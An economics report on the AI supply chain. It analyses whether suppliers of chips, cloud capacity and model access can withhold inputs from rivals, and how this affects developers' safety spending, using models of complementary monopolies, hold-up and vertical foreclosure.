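# Withholding chips, cloud capacity and model weights: can AI suppliers shape their rivals' spending on safety?

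## The AI supply chain and the ways a supplier can withhold

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations whose products go into building and running an AI model: chipmakers, cloud companies that rent out computing capacity, data owners, model developers, and businesses that turn models into products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. It identifies about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Many are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and a handful of firms appear almost everywhere in the network.

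Firms that supply chips or cloud capacity may have influence over every developer that buys from them, since a developer without either cannot train a large model. A supplier could improve safety by selling only to developers that test their models properly. It could also harm safety by cutting off a rival, which might then skimp on testing to keep up.

### From lithography machines to applications

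Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip circuits on silicon wafers. Nikon and Canon also build lithography machines, but neither has managed to bring this technology to market, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

Chip factories use these machines to make chips that other companies design. TSMC's factory in Taiwan makes nearly all the world's accelerators, the chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. TSMC's customers include firms that compete fiercely with one another.

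An accelerator also needs very fast memory right beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it. Packaging then joins the memory and processor into one working unit. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators and supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Its CUDA software, which most AI programmers already know, helps it keep customers. Google designs the main alternative, the TPU, and the chip company Broadcom ships it. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of those shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. AMD, Amazon and China's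 Huawei also design accelerators.

Most developers rent at least some of their compute, meaning processing capacity, from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, with shares of 26%, 19% and 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specific to AI, so chip ownership is a better guide to who supplies AI compute. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius specialise in renting out AI capacity, and model developers have started renting it out too. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in February 2026, and Anthropic both entered the top ten cloud suppliers that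 autumn.

Data has no comparable gatekeeper. Developers collect much of it from the open web and buy the rest. Scale AI and Mercor sell labelled examples and human judgements of a model's answers. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI under agreements that run out in 2027. Reddit controls little of the world's text, but it is the only company that can license those posts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to the strongest models over the internet. The model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish their weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and alter the model. A developer can quickly cut off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded.

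The last stage of the chain is applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service tools. Many companies make them, and none dominates. The model developers are among the largest. A firm that works at two or more stages is vertically integrated. Google is the extreme case, since it designs accelerators, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and uses them in its own products.

### Why one missing input matters so much

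*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), along with the skilled people who combine them. These inputs are complements, so a lack of one lowers the value of the others. Accelerators, for example, are of little use to a developer that has no data to train on.

How badly a shortage hurts a developer depends on how easily it can replace the scarce input with another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input cannot replace another and rises as replacement gets easier. A developer that cannot get Nvidia's chips may be able to rework its software for Google's, but more data would not make up for the missing chips.

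Some inputs are also much easier to withhold than others. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. They also argue that it is excludable, because a seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer, and quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their performance. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, so anyone who wants to withhold them has to keep them secret.

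### What counts as withholding

Withholding means refusing, rationing, overpricing, degrading or attaching conditions to an input that a supplier could provide. The main forms are easiest to see in examples, all but one of them invented:

- *Refusal.* A cloud company declines to rent capacity to a particular developer at any price.
- *Rationing.* A chipmaker with more orders than chips fills one customer's order in full and sends another half of what it asked for.
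- *Price.* A cloud company that trains its own models charges an outside developer far more for an hour on a chip than its own researchers pay.
- *Quality.* A supplier sells one buyer last year's accelerators and keeps the new ones for others.
- *Licence terms.* A developer lets customers build on its model but forbids them to train a competing model on the answers.
- *Tiered access.* In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model, which had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, from the public and gave it to selected organisations.
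- *Conditional supply.* A cloud company rents its largest clusters only to developers that let outside testers examine their models.

Anthropic has described several of these as dangers to its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public, that the big cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity. Lawyers write such warnings to cover what might happen, so this is poor evidence that any cloud company has done it, but it does show that a leading developer takes the possibility seriously enough to tell investors.

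Whether a supplier can do more harm by raising its price or by refusing to sell depends on the input's share of the buyer's costs. Akimitsu uses a standard result: for a firm that keeps its costs as low as it can, a small rise in an input's price, say 1%, raises the cost of the product by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a tiny share that even a steep price rise hardly matters, but a chipmaker that cannot get any is in trouble. Compute is a much larger share of an AI developer's costs, so a cloud company can hurt a developer just by raising prices. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If compute made up half of a developer's costs, a 10% price rise would add about 5% to the total.

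The words "could provide" make the definition hard to apply. Demand for AI hardware often exceeds supply, as the OECD notes, so an unfilled order may mean that the supplier is deliberately withholding from a customer, or only that it has no capacity left. Telling these apart requires knowing which other customers were waiting and what they received, and suppliers seldom publish that.

Input foreclosure is a narrower kind of withholding, in which a supplier competes with its customers and aims to weaken them. A cloud company with its own chatbot would be doing this if it raised the price it charges a rival chatbot's developer for computing in order to win over the rival's users. Outsiders can't observe a supplier's aims directly. A developer that keeps its best model from the public for fear of misuse also keeps it from competitors who want to build on it, whether or not it means to.

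Safety investment is what a developer spends, in money, compute or delay, to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe. A company that delays the release of a finished model for two months while testers try to misuse it is making a safety investment, even if the testers cost little.

### Three kinds of supplier

A supplier's motives depend on how else it makes money.

TSMC makes chips but offers no chatbot, so it has no obvious reason to care which developer wins. If it turns a customer away, it loses the sale unless another customer takes the same capacity at the same price, which is quite likely in a shortage. It might still withhold supply to push up prices, obey a government or protect its reputation.

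Some suppliers sell compute to their rivals, which earns them money but also strengthens a competitor. Google sells TPU capacity to Anthropic, and OpenAI said in October 2026 that it plans to buy TPUs, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. Both companies' models compete with Google's Gemini. SpaceX's AI business also competes with Anthropic, which has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for compute over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

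Other suppliers own shares in their buyers. ASML holds about 11% of the French developer Mistral, though its machines reach Mistral only through other firms' chips. Nvidia invested in xAI in January 2026, and over the last three quarters it spent 58% of its operating cash flow on stakes and acquisitions, according to JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. A supplier that owns part of a buyer loses when the buyer does badly, so it has a reason to keep that buyer well supplied and to be less generous to the buyer's competitors.

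Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cloud company would earn $1 billion from renting capacity to a developer, and nobody else wants the capacity. If the company only sells capacity, refusing costs it $1 billion. If it also has its own model, and refusing would bring it customers worth $2 billion in profit, it gains $1 billion overall. If it also owns a tenth of the developer, and refusing would cut the developer's value by $5 billion, it loses $500 million on its stake, which halves the gain. A stake of a fifth would eliminate the gain.

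Real suppliers often combine these roles. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply it with compute and compete with it in AI, and 47% of its 2025 sales went through their clouds. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that this could influence how they allocate compute. The Anthropic shares that the two companies receive carry no votes while they hold them, thezvi notes, so they profit from its success without a shareholder's usual say in how it is run.

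A single deal can also change a supplier from one kind to another. Scale AI was preparing training data for Google when Meta, a Google competitor, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

### Can it, would it gain, and does safety rise?

A supplier's power to change a developer's behaviour by withholding depends mostly on whether the developer can find another source, and how quickly. Contracts and competition law also limit the supplier.

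A supplier may never use its power to withhold if it wouldn't profit from doing so. The calculations above are a start on estimating whether it would, but they leave out a good deal, including the buyer's response. A developer that fears being cut off may design its own chips, and the supplier would then lose that customer permanently.

A developer denied compute could plausibly spend either more or less on safety. Less compute could slow a race between developers and leave more time for testing. But safety work also takes compute, and a developer short of it may cut testing before training. Much depends on the safety-performance trade-off, the extent to which a more capable system is harder to make safe. The developer's customers also affect its spending. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more risk-averse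 buyers than consumers, so a developer that sells mainly to them may keep up its testing even when money is tight.

No single kind of evidence settles all three questions. An economist can use a formal model to work out exactly what follows from stated assumptions and when the answer changes, but not whether real firms fit those assumptions. In a laboratory game, volunteers play competing developers for small sums. The experimenter can change one thing at a time, which is impossible in a real industry, but a student with a few dollars at stake is a poor substitute for a company with billions. Measurements of market share and prices help to show who might be able to withhold. Akimitsu cautions that a high share can come from efficiency as well as from weak competition, and Cen and colleagues caution that public documents leave out private deals. Recorded cases show what suppliers have done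 and how buyers responded, but the parties usually dispute the motive, and a threat that worked quietly leaves no record. Lawyers can work out what a supplier may refuse and which conditions it may attach, but not what it would choose to do.

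## Theory: how complementary inputs shape prices and the power to refuse

A developer needs several inputs at once, and often a different firm controls each of them. Analysis of this arrangement goes back to the French mathematician Augustin Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). Cournot imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc, both used only to make brass. He proved that brass would cost more than if a single monopolist owned both metals, and that the two monopolists together would earn less than the single owner.

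### Cournot's result

Suppose that each unit of an AI service needs one unit of chips and one unit of cloud capacity, that both inputs cost nothing to provide, and that buyers take Q = 100 − P units when the total price is P.

A firm that owns both inputs earns P × (100 − P). This is largest at a price of 50, where the firm sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

If the inputs instead have separate owners, who charge c for chips and d for cloud capacity, the chip owner earns c × (100 − c − d). If it takes d as given, its best price is (100 − d)/2, and by the same reasoning the cloud owner's best price is (100 − c)/2. Both conditions hold only when each charges 33.3. The total price is then 66.7, sales fall to 33.3 units, and the owners earn 1,111 each. With n owners, each charges 100/(n + 1).

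| Separate owners | Price each charges | Total price | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

Two owners could together match the single owner's profit if each charged 25 and earned 1,250. But if the chip owner alone raises its price to 37.5, sales drop from 50 to 37.5 and its own profit rises to 1,406. The cloud owner loses 312.5, twice what the chip owner gains, but the chip owner doesn't bear that loss, so it raises its price anyway. The cloud owner has the same incentive to raise its price.

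*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) shows that the total price is usually even higher when one seller sets its price first and the other responds than when both choose simultaneously. In the example, a chip owner that moves first charges 50, the cloud owner adds 25, and the buyer pays 75, the same total as with three owners who set prices at the same time. AI supply looks more like the sequential case, since a cloud company knows what it paid for its accelerators before it sets its own prices.

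Economists have found the same pattern outside metals and chips. *On Cournot's theory of oligopoly with perfect complements* (Amir and Gama, 2025) lists patents that a new product needs together, permits from several corrupt officials, and tolls on the Rhine, where 79 places served as toll stations at some time between 800 and 1800. Amir and Gama also prove that when one seller raises its price, the others may cut theirs, but never by enough to stop the total from rising.

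A developer that sells two complementary services avoids the problem because it sets both prices itself. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models one such company, which sells both fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) and inference (running the finished model).

### Why each supplier wants the other inputs cheap

The chip owner earns 1,111 when cloud capacity costs 33.3. If cloud capacity cost 10, the chip owner would charge 45 and earn 2,025. So the cheaper the rest of the service is, the more the chip owner earns.

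Safety work can raise the price of the combined product. Suppose the cloud owner in the example is replaced by a model developer, which starts to run a safety filter on every answer at a cost of 10 per unit. The developer raises its price from 33.3 to 40, and the chip owner does best by cutting its price from 33.3 to 30. Buyers pay 3.3 more, and each firm's margin shrinks by 3.3. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) derives the general rule that pairs of firms such as Microsoft and Intel earn equal margins however different their costs, so the two firms in effect split equally any costs that aren't passed on to customers.

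This gives a chip supplier a financial reason to prefer buyers that spend little on safety, unless the spending attracts enough customers to make up for it. It also means the developer doesn't pay the full cost of the filter. But the developer does pay the full cost of testing a model once before release, because a one-off cost doesn't change the most profitable price.

A shortage can stop producers from passing an added cost on to buyers. Cournot considered an input whose many competing producers were already making as much as they could. Because buyers are competing for a fixed amount, the price stays the same and the added cost comes entirely out of the producers' profits. If chipmakers in that position had to check what each customer did about safety, the checks would reduce their profits but wouldn't make chips more expensive.

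Chips and models differ from copper and zinc in that an accelerator is useful without any particular model, but a model is useless without accelerators. *One-Way Essential Complements* (Chen and Nalebuff, 2006) studies this case. Suppose customers value chips at anything from $0 to $100 and a certain model at anything from $0 to $40 more. By the paper's equations, if a separate monopolist sells the model, it charges about $18, and the chip seller charges $53 and earns $28 per potential customer. If the model is free, the chip seller can charge $60 and earn $36. The chip seller may therefore profit from building a model and giving it away.

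Nvidia's behaviour fits this quite well, since wider use of open-weight models would raise chip sales (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion over five years on models with published weights. In July 2026 Nvidia also joined an alliance in favour of open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) contrasts this support with the position of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make their money by selling access to models that only they hold. But Nvidia also has other motives, such as responding to competition from Chinese models and keeping developers on its hardware (The Decoder).

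Chen and Nalebuff also conclude that the seller of an essential product has no reason to degrade a complement made by someone else, even if it sells its own version. This conclusion depends on the seller being able to collect its profit through the price of the essential product, and it can fail when a supplier competes with its buyers.

### What happens when firms negotiate

In Cournot's model, sellers post a price and let buyers take as much as they like. Large companies often negotiate contracts instead, and *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber, 2016) argues that Cournot's result does not hold when they do. In Spulber's model, each supplier first commits to a maximum quantity, then bargains over its price with each buyer. Bargaining gives every supplier a fixed share of the total profit, so they all want to maximize that total.

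If two suppliers and the firm that combines their inputs have equal bargaining power, the demand curve used above gives an output of 50 rather than 33.3. The service sells for 50, and each of the three firms gets 16.7 per unit. Together they earn 2,500, as much as a single owner would. Qualcomm, a chip company, helped to fund the research and has an interest in the question because it licenses patents to phone makers, but the algebra is easy to check.

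Buyers and sellers can get a similar result with a two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee with a price per unit. The supplier can take its profit through the fee and leave the unit price low. Toxvaerd finds in *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* that such tariffs remove the inefficiency that flat prices create. However, Bryan and Hovenkamp show in *Profitable Double Marginalization* that separate markups can raise the sellers' joint profits when the sellers face competitors.

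A developer that signs a multi-billion-dollar contract is closer to Spulber's model, while a start-up that rents by the hour at list prices is closer to Cournot's. The stacked markups therefore probably fall more heavily on small developers than on leading ones. A supplier that negotiates can still refuse to supply, and in Spulber's model this stops production, because output equals the smallest quantity any supplier offers.

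### How substitution sets leverage

Few inputs are perfect complements. Economists often describe the cases in between with a CES production function, whose name stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on compute (C) and everything else (L), it is

Y = (½C^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is output, which here could mean research progress or the quality of a model, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. Set both inputs and output to 1, then cut compute by 90% and leave everything else alone:

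| Elasticity of substitution | Output left | Value of one more unit of the other input, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 3% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 43% | 66% |

If the developer's output was worth $10 billion, the cut would cost it $8.2 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and $5.7 billion at 2. Those are also the most it would pay to avoid the cut, so they measure the supplier's leverage. The last column shows how a compute shortage also reduces the value of hiring researchers. At an elasticity of 0.5, another researcher would add almost nothing to output. Cournot found the same effect in market prices, where expanding the supply of one metal raises the price of the other.

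The elasticity matters much less for partial cuts than for a complete one. Halving compute leaves 67% of output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 73% at 2. Cutting off compute completely leaves nothing at 0.5 or 1, but a quarter of output at 2. So a supplier that rations a developer mildly can learn little about what would happen if it refused altogether.

It is still unclear which elasticity applies to AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it at about 2.6 or about zero for AI research, depending on how the role of compute is specified.

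The example also assumes that one supplier controls all the compute. If a supplier withholds 30% of the compute and the developer can't replace any of it, the developer still produces 82% of its original output, even at an elasticity of 0.5. If other suppliers can fill the gap at the same price, the refusal has no effect.

### One refusal or many

Suppose a developer has five suppliers, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing to supply it. If the developer needs all five and can't replace any of them, a single refusal forces it to stop, and the chance of that is 67%. If the five sell interchangeable chips, the developer has to stop only if all of them refuse, and the chance is 0.03%. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, because suppliers that read the same alarming test results or answer to the same government would tend to refuse together. That would bring the two figures closer.

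A supplier that refuses to sell loses revenue, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk. Its competitors may profit. In Cournot's better-known model, two owners of identical mineral springs compete for the same customers. With the demand curve used above, each sells 33.3 units at a price of 33.3 and earns 1,111. If one owner withdraws, the other becomes a monopolist, sells 50 units at 50 and earns 2,500. A chip supplier in the same position that withdrew for safety reasons would give up 1,111 and raise its competitor's earnings by 1,389, and buyers would still get three-quarters as many chips as before.

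When one refusal is enough, the situation resembles the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985. *Let George Do It* describes the game as one in which each player can choose to make a sacrifice, and the whole group benefits if at least one does. Weesie and Franzen include a committee member's veto among their examples.

Each player would prefer that someone else volunteer, so in equilibrium each volunteers only some of the time. If volunteering costs a fifth of what each player gains from it, two players each volunteer with a probability of 80%, and nobody does so 4% of the time. With ten players, each volunteers only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17%. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people in larger groups volunteered less in the laboratory, but the prediction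 about groups with no volunteer matched the results less well.

The game doesn't fit perfect complements exactly, because once one supplier refuses, the developer has no use for the other inputs and the other suppliers lose their sales to it too. A supplier that waits for another to refuse avoids only the costs that fall on the refuser alone, such as a lawsuit, an angry government, or other customers looking for a more dependable source. Weesie and Franzen predict more volunteering when the volunteers split the cost, so several suppliers might refuse together when none would alone, if competition law let them agree to.

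In the real supply chain, a refusal by one supplier has the most force near the beginning, where ASML and TSMC are sole or near-sole suppliers. But ASML sells to chip factories, which keep the machines they already have and serve many designers, so it could slow the whole industry over several years but couldn't easily single out one careless developer. A cloud company can refuse a particular developer, but that developer might then buy capacity from a competitor.

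### When refusing pays the supplier

A supplier that cares only about its own profits should withhold if

fall in the probability of disaster × what the disaster would cost the supplier > margin it gives up.

Suppose a supplier worth $5 trillion would earn a $10 billion margin from selling to a developer, and an AI disaster would wipe out the supplier's entire value. The margin is 0.2% of that value, so refusing to sell pays if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A supplier with enough to lose can therefore have a purely financial reason to refuse.

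A margin of $10 billion is realistic. Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that gross margin, Nvidia would earn $10 billion on about $13.4 billion of sales, or an eighth of the quarter's data-centre revenue.

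In a shortage, a supplier that refuses an order loses far less margin because it can resell the chips. NVIDIA (2025) announced in November that cloud GPUs, the accelerators that cloud companies rent out, were "sold out". If a supplier could resell 90% of a refused order at the same price, it would lose only $1 billion, and a fall of 0.02 points would be enough. But reselling also weakens the refusal, since an equally careless developer could buy the chips and create the same danger.

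A supplier that finds no replacement buyer may lose more than its margin. By October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. A supplier that must pay for the components whether or not it sells the chips loses the whole $13.4 billion, which raises the threshold to a fall of 0.27 points. Owning shares in customers can raise it further. Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $109.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). If a refusal reduced the value of those stakes by 5%, Nvidia would lose another $5.5 billion.

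The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would destroy the supplier. If it destroyed only a quarter of the supplier's value, the probability of disaster would have to fall by 0.8 points. And if the developer can get the same chips elsewhere, the probability doesn't fall at all, so the supplier fails the test however much it has at stake.

The probability is harder to estimate. No supplier can tell to within a fifth of a percentage point how much one sale changes the chance of catastrophe. But its accountants can calculate quite precisely the margin it would lose by refusing, so managers who distrust guesses will tend to sell.

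The test also leaves out what everyone else would lose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion. Reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would then be worth $10 billion to the world, so a refusal that reduces it by between 0.01 and 0.2 points could benefit the world but cost the supplier money. The lower figure is somewhat too low because it ignores what the developer and its customers lose by going without the chips. But the gap is wide, which suggests that suppliers acting in their own interest would refuse too rarely on safety grounds.

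### Hold-up and long-lived safety work

The possibility of withholding can change what a developer does, even if the supplier never withholds anything. Hold-up occurs when a buyer invests in something that depends on a particular supplier, and the supplier then uses that dependence to demand better terms. A buyer who expects this invests less. Balkenborg, Kaplan and Miller (2010), in *A simple economic teaching experiment on the hold-up problem*, attribute hold-up to contracts that can't cover every eventuality, which leaves the parties to renegotiate after the buyer has invested.

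Feinberg and Kamien (2001), in *Highway robbery*, use a road with two owners as a metaphor. Suppose a traveller values the journey at 100 and pays 40 to enter the first stretch. The 40 is already spent when the traveller reaches the second gate, so the owner there can charge almost 100. A traveller who foresees this stays at home, and neither owner earns anything. *Hold-up and Repeated Interaction* finds that sales can stop when the parties deal only once, and that repeated dealing eases the problem. A cloud company that hopes to serve a developer for a decade therefore has some reason not to overcharge it in the second year.

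Suppose a developer could spend $60 million on a monitoring system designed around one supplier's chips. The system would bring the developer $100 million over five years, through fewer costly failures and customers who will pay for reliability. If the developer expects the supplier to raise its prices afterwards and take half of that benefit, it expects to get back only $50 million, so it doesn't build the system.

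This project is still worth building unless the developer thinks a squeeze is more than 80% likely, so a mild fear of hold-up wouldn't stop it. If the system cost $90 million, a probability above 20% would be enough to stop it. Projects with low returns are the most vulnerable to hold-up, and many safety projects have low returns for the company that pays for them because most of the benefit goes to others.

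The risk of hold-up is greatest for safety work that takes years to produce benefits and is hard to move to another supplier, such as a secure data centre or monitoring software that relies on features of one chip. A set of test questions, or a team that is good at finding flaws, isn't exposed because the developer can take it to any supplier. Capability work can also be exposed, for example when a developer rewrites its training software for a new accelerator. Fear of hold-up may therefore reduce spending on both safety and capabilities, and theory alone doesn't determine which falls further.

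A developer can protect itself by using a second supplier, designing its own chips or signing a long contract before it invests. A contract that guarantees supply for five years makes it safer to build the monitoring system, but it also prevents the supplier from cutting off a developer that later becomes careless, unless the contract allows this for safety failures.

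## Theory: when a supplier profits from shutting out its rivals

In the 1970s the legal scholars Robert Bork and Richard Posner, leading figures in the Chicago School of competition policy, argued that a monopolist supplier does not need to cut off customers that compete with it. Their reasoning, as Rey and Tirole (2006) explain in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, is that the final product yields only one monopoly profit, and a firm that controls an essential input can collect all of it through the input's price.

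Suppose one company owns all the chips, which cost nothing to make. Each unit of a chatbot service needs one chip, and users buy 100 − P units at a price of P. If many developers compete to sell the service and have no other costs, the chip owner can charge them 50 per chip. Competition holds the price of the service at 50, so users buy 50 units and the chip owner earns 2,500. It would earn the same if it shut out every developer and ran the only chatbot itself.

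A chip owner can even earn less by refusing to sell to its rivals. If its own chatbot costs 10 per unit to run and the other developers' chatbots cost 5, it earns 2,256 by selling them chips at 47.5 each, but only 2,025 by shutting them out.

This argument assumes that the supplier has a complete monopoly, can set any price it likes and can stick to its terms. It also assumes that buyers compete hard and need a fixed amount of the input per unit of output. Salop and Scheffman (1983) point out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that few industries meet all these conditions.

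### A monopolist that cannot keep its word

Hart and Tirole (1990) dropped the assumption that the supplier can stick to its terms. Suppose only two developers buy chips, and each negotiates in secret. The chip owner would earn 2,500 by selling each developer 25 chips for 1,250. But after the second developer has agreed, the owner can sell the first one 37.5 chips instead. The price of the service then falls from 50 to 37.5. The first developer takes in 1,406 rather than 1,250, and can share the extra 156 with the chip owner. The second developer has paid 1,250 for chips that bring in only 938.

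The second developer can foresee this, so it won't pay 1,250. In equilibrium, each developer buys 33.3 chips and the owner earns 2,222. With ten developers, the owner earns only 826. Cournot's separate sellers earn the same totals.

The chip owner can bring its profit back to 2,500 by buying one developer, or signing an exclusive contract with one, and refusing to supply the others. This raises its profit by 278 when there are two developers and by 1,674 when there are ten, so the motive to shut out rivals is strongest where developers compete hardest.

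The result requires secret or renegotiable contracts. It also requires that a developer who gets an unexpected offer doesn't assume its competitor got the same one. The supplier has no reason to exclude if something else makes its promise believable, such as a reputation for restraint or a visible limit on capacity, both of which Rey and Tirole mention. A chip shortage should therefore weaken this motive, because a supplier with no spare chips can't oversupply the market. Rey and Tirole also warn that a law requiring equal terms for all buyers could raise prices, since it would stop the secret deals that keep prices down.

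The evidence for this theory is mixed. In a laboratory test that Stephen Martin and two colleagues published in 2001, secret offers often led to higher output and lower profits than public offers or integration, as the theory predicts. But the players' guesses about each other's offers varied widely, and bargaining also affected the results. One field study that Rey and Tirole review found that American cable companies with their own channels excluded rival channels. Another found that US Steel's takeover of iron-ore properties probably benefited the railways that bought its steel, though a later economist disputed this.

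The result changes if another chipmaker can supply the same chips at a cost of 20 each. If the first chipmaker buys one of the two developers, it still sells chips to the other, at 20 each. The outside developer's output falls from 33.3 to 20 units, its profit falls from 544 to 400, and users pay 40 rather than 33.3. The merged firm earns 322 more than its two parts earned separately. If the second chipmaker's cost were 5 per chip, the gain would be only about 103.

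So a supplier may keep selling to a competitor while weakening it. Google's sales of TPU capacity to Anthropic don't rule out foreclosure, but they aren't evidence of it either.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also profit by making its rivals' inputs more expensive without cutting off their supply. Salop and Scheffman compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors close. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, because a competitor with higher costs produces less and lets the firm raise its own price. The firm therefore doesn't need large reserves to cover losses, and it can profit even if the competitor stays in business.

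The strategy is sure to pay if

rise in the market price, with the firm's output unchanged > rise in the firm's own average cost.

Suppose a firm adds 10 to its small competitors' cost of making each extra unit. If a price rise of 1 makes customers buy one unit fewer and competitors produce one unit more, the market price rises by 5. The strategy is then profitable as long as the firm's own average cost rises by less than 5. If the same price rise of 1 made customers buy four units fewer, the market price would rise by only 2.

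*Exclusion and Antitrust* gives an example from 1914, when the aluminium company Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to deny power to its competitors. Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) also analyses "overbuying", in which a firm buys more of an input than it needs in order to drive up the price for others. A large AI developer could do this by reserving cloud capacity that it doesn't intend to use. This would raise the developer's own costs too, so the tactic would work only if it hurt competitors more.

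Safety rules can have the same effect. A mandatory product standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to a dominant firm, according to the 1983 paper. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $50 million on testing. That would be 0.5% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 50% for one with sales of $100 million. The rule might still be worth having, but the large developer would have a commercial reason to support it.

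Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, show that a supplier can gain from shutting out rivals even without a monopoly. Suppose two chipmakers compete so hard that neither makes a profit. One merges with a developer and stops selling to other developers. The other chipmaker is now those developers' only supplier and can raise its price, which makes them weaker competitors to the merged firm.

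This requires the merged firm not to resume selling chips, even though it could profit by slightly undercutting the remaining chipmaker. The remaining chipmaker must also charge only by the unit, because if it could also charge a fixed fee, it would have no reason to set a high unit price. Charging only by the unit is plausible for access to models, which usually has a price per unit of text, but less plausible for large, negotiated cloud contracts.

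### A model of access to AI models

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies these ideas to a company that sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. Such a company could give its competitors slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features without changing its price.

The players are one provider, several identical competing developers, and consumers. The provider first sets an access fee, the quality of service that its own application gets, and the quality that competitors get. The competitors see these terms and decide whether to enter. The active firms then decide how much work to put into their applications and what to charge. Finally, each consumer chooses one application or none.

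The difference between the provider's own quality of service and its competitors' is

quality gap = (1/γ) × {α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η / q}.

The symbols mean:

- α: the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service
- m: the provider's profit per user of its own application
- S and s: the market shares of the provider's application and of each competitor
- p: the access fee that each active competitor pays
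- ρ: the probability that a competitor enters
- η: the percentage rise in that probability when service quality rises by 1%
- q: the quality of service that competitors receive
- γ: how steeply the cost of better service rises

The first term inside the curly brackets is what the provider gains when users move to its own application. The second is the access revenue it loses when competitors leave. The provider profits from degrading competitors' service if the first term is larger.

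This example uses invented values: α = 0.75, m = 5/3, S = 0.4, s = 0.05, p = 0.3, ρ = 0.6, η = 0.5, q = 0.4 and γ = 0.5. Service quality is 0.6 for the provider's application and 0.4 for its competitors, so the gap is 0.2. The table changes one value at a time and holds market shares, entry and service quality fixed.

| Change | Gain from users | Access revenue lost | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
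| None | 0.325 | 0.225 | Yes |
| Competitors leave more readily (η = 0.8) | 0.325 | 0.360 | No |
| Higher access fee (p = 0.45) | 0.325 | 0.338 | No |
| The model matters less (α = 0.5) | 0.217 | 0.225 | No |
| Half the profit per user (m = 5/6) | 0.163 | 0.225 | No |

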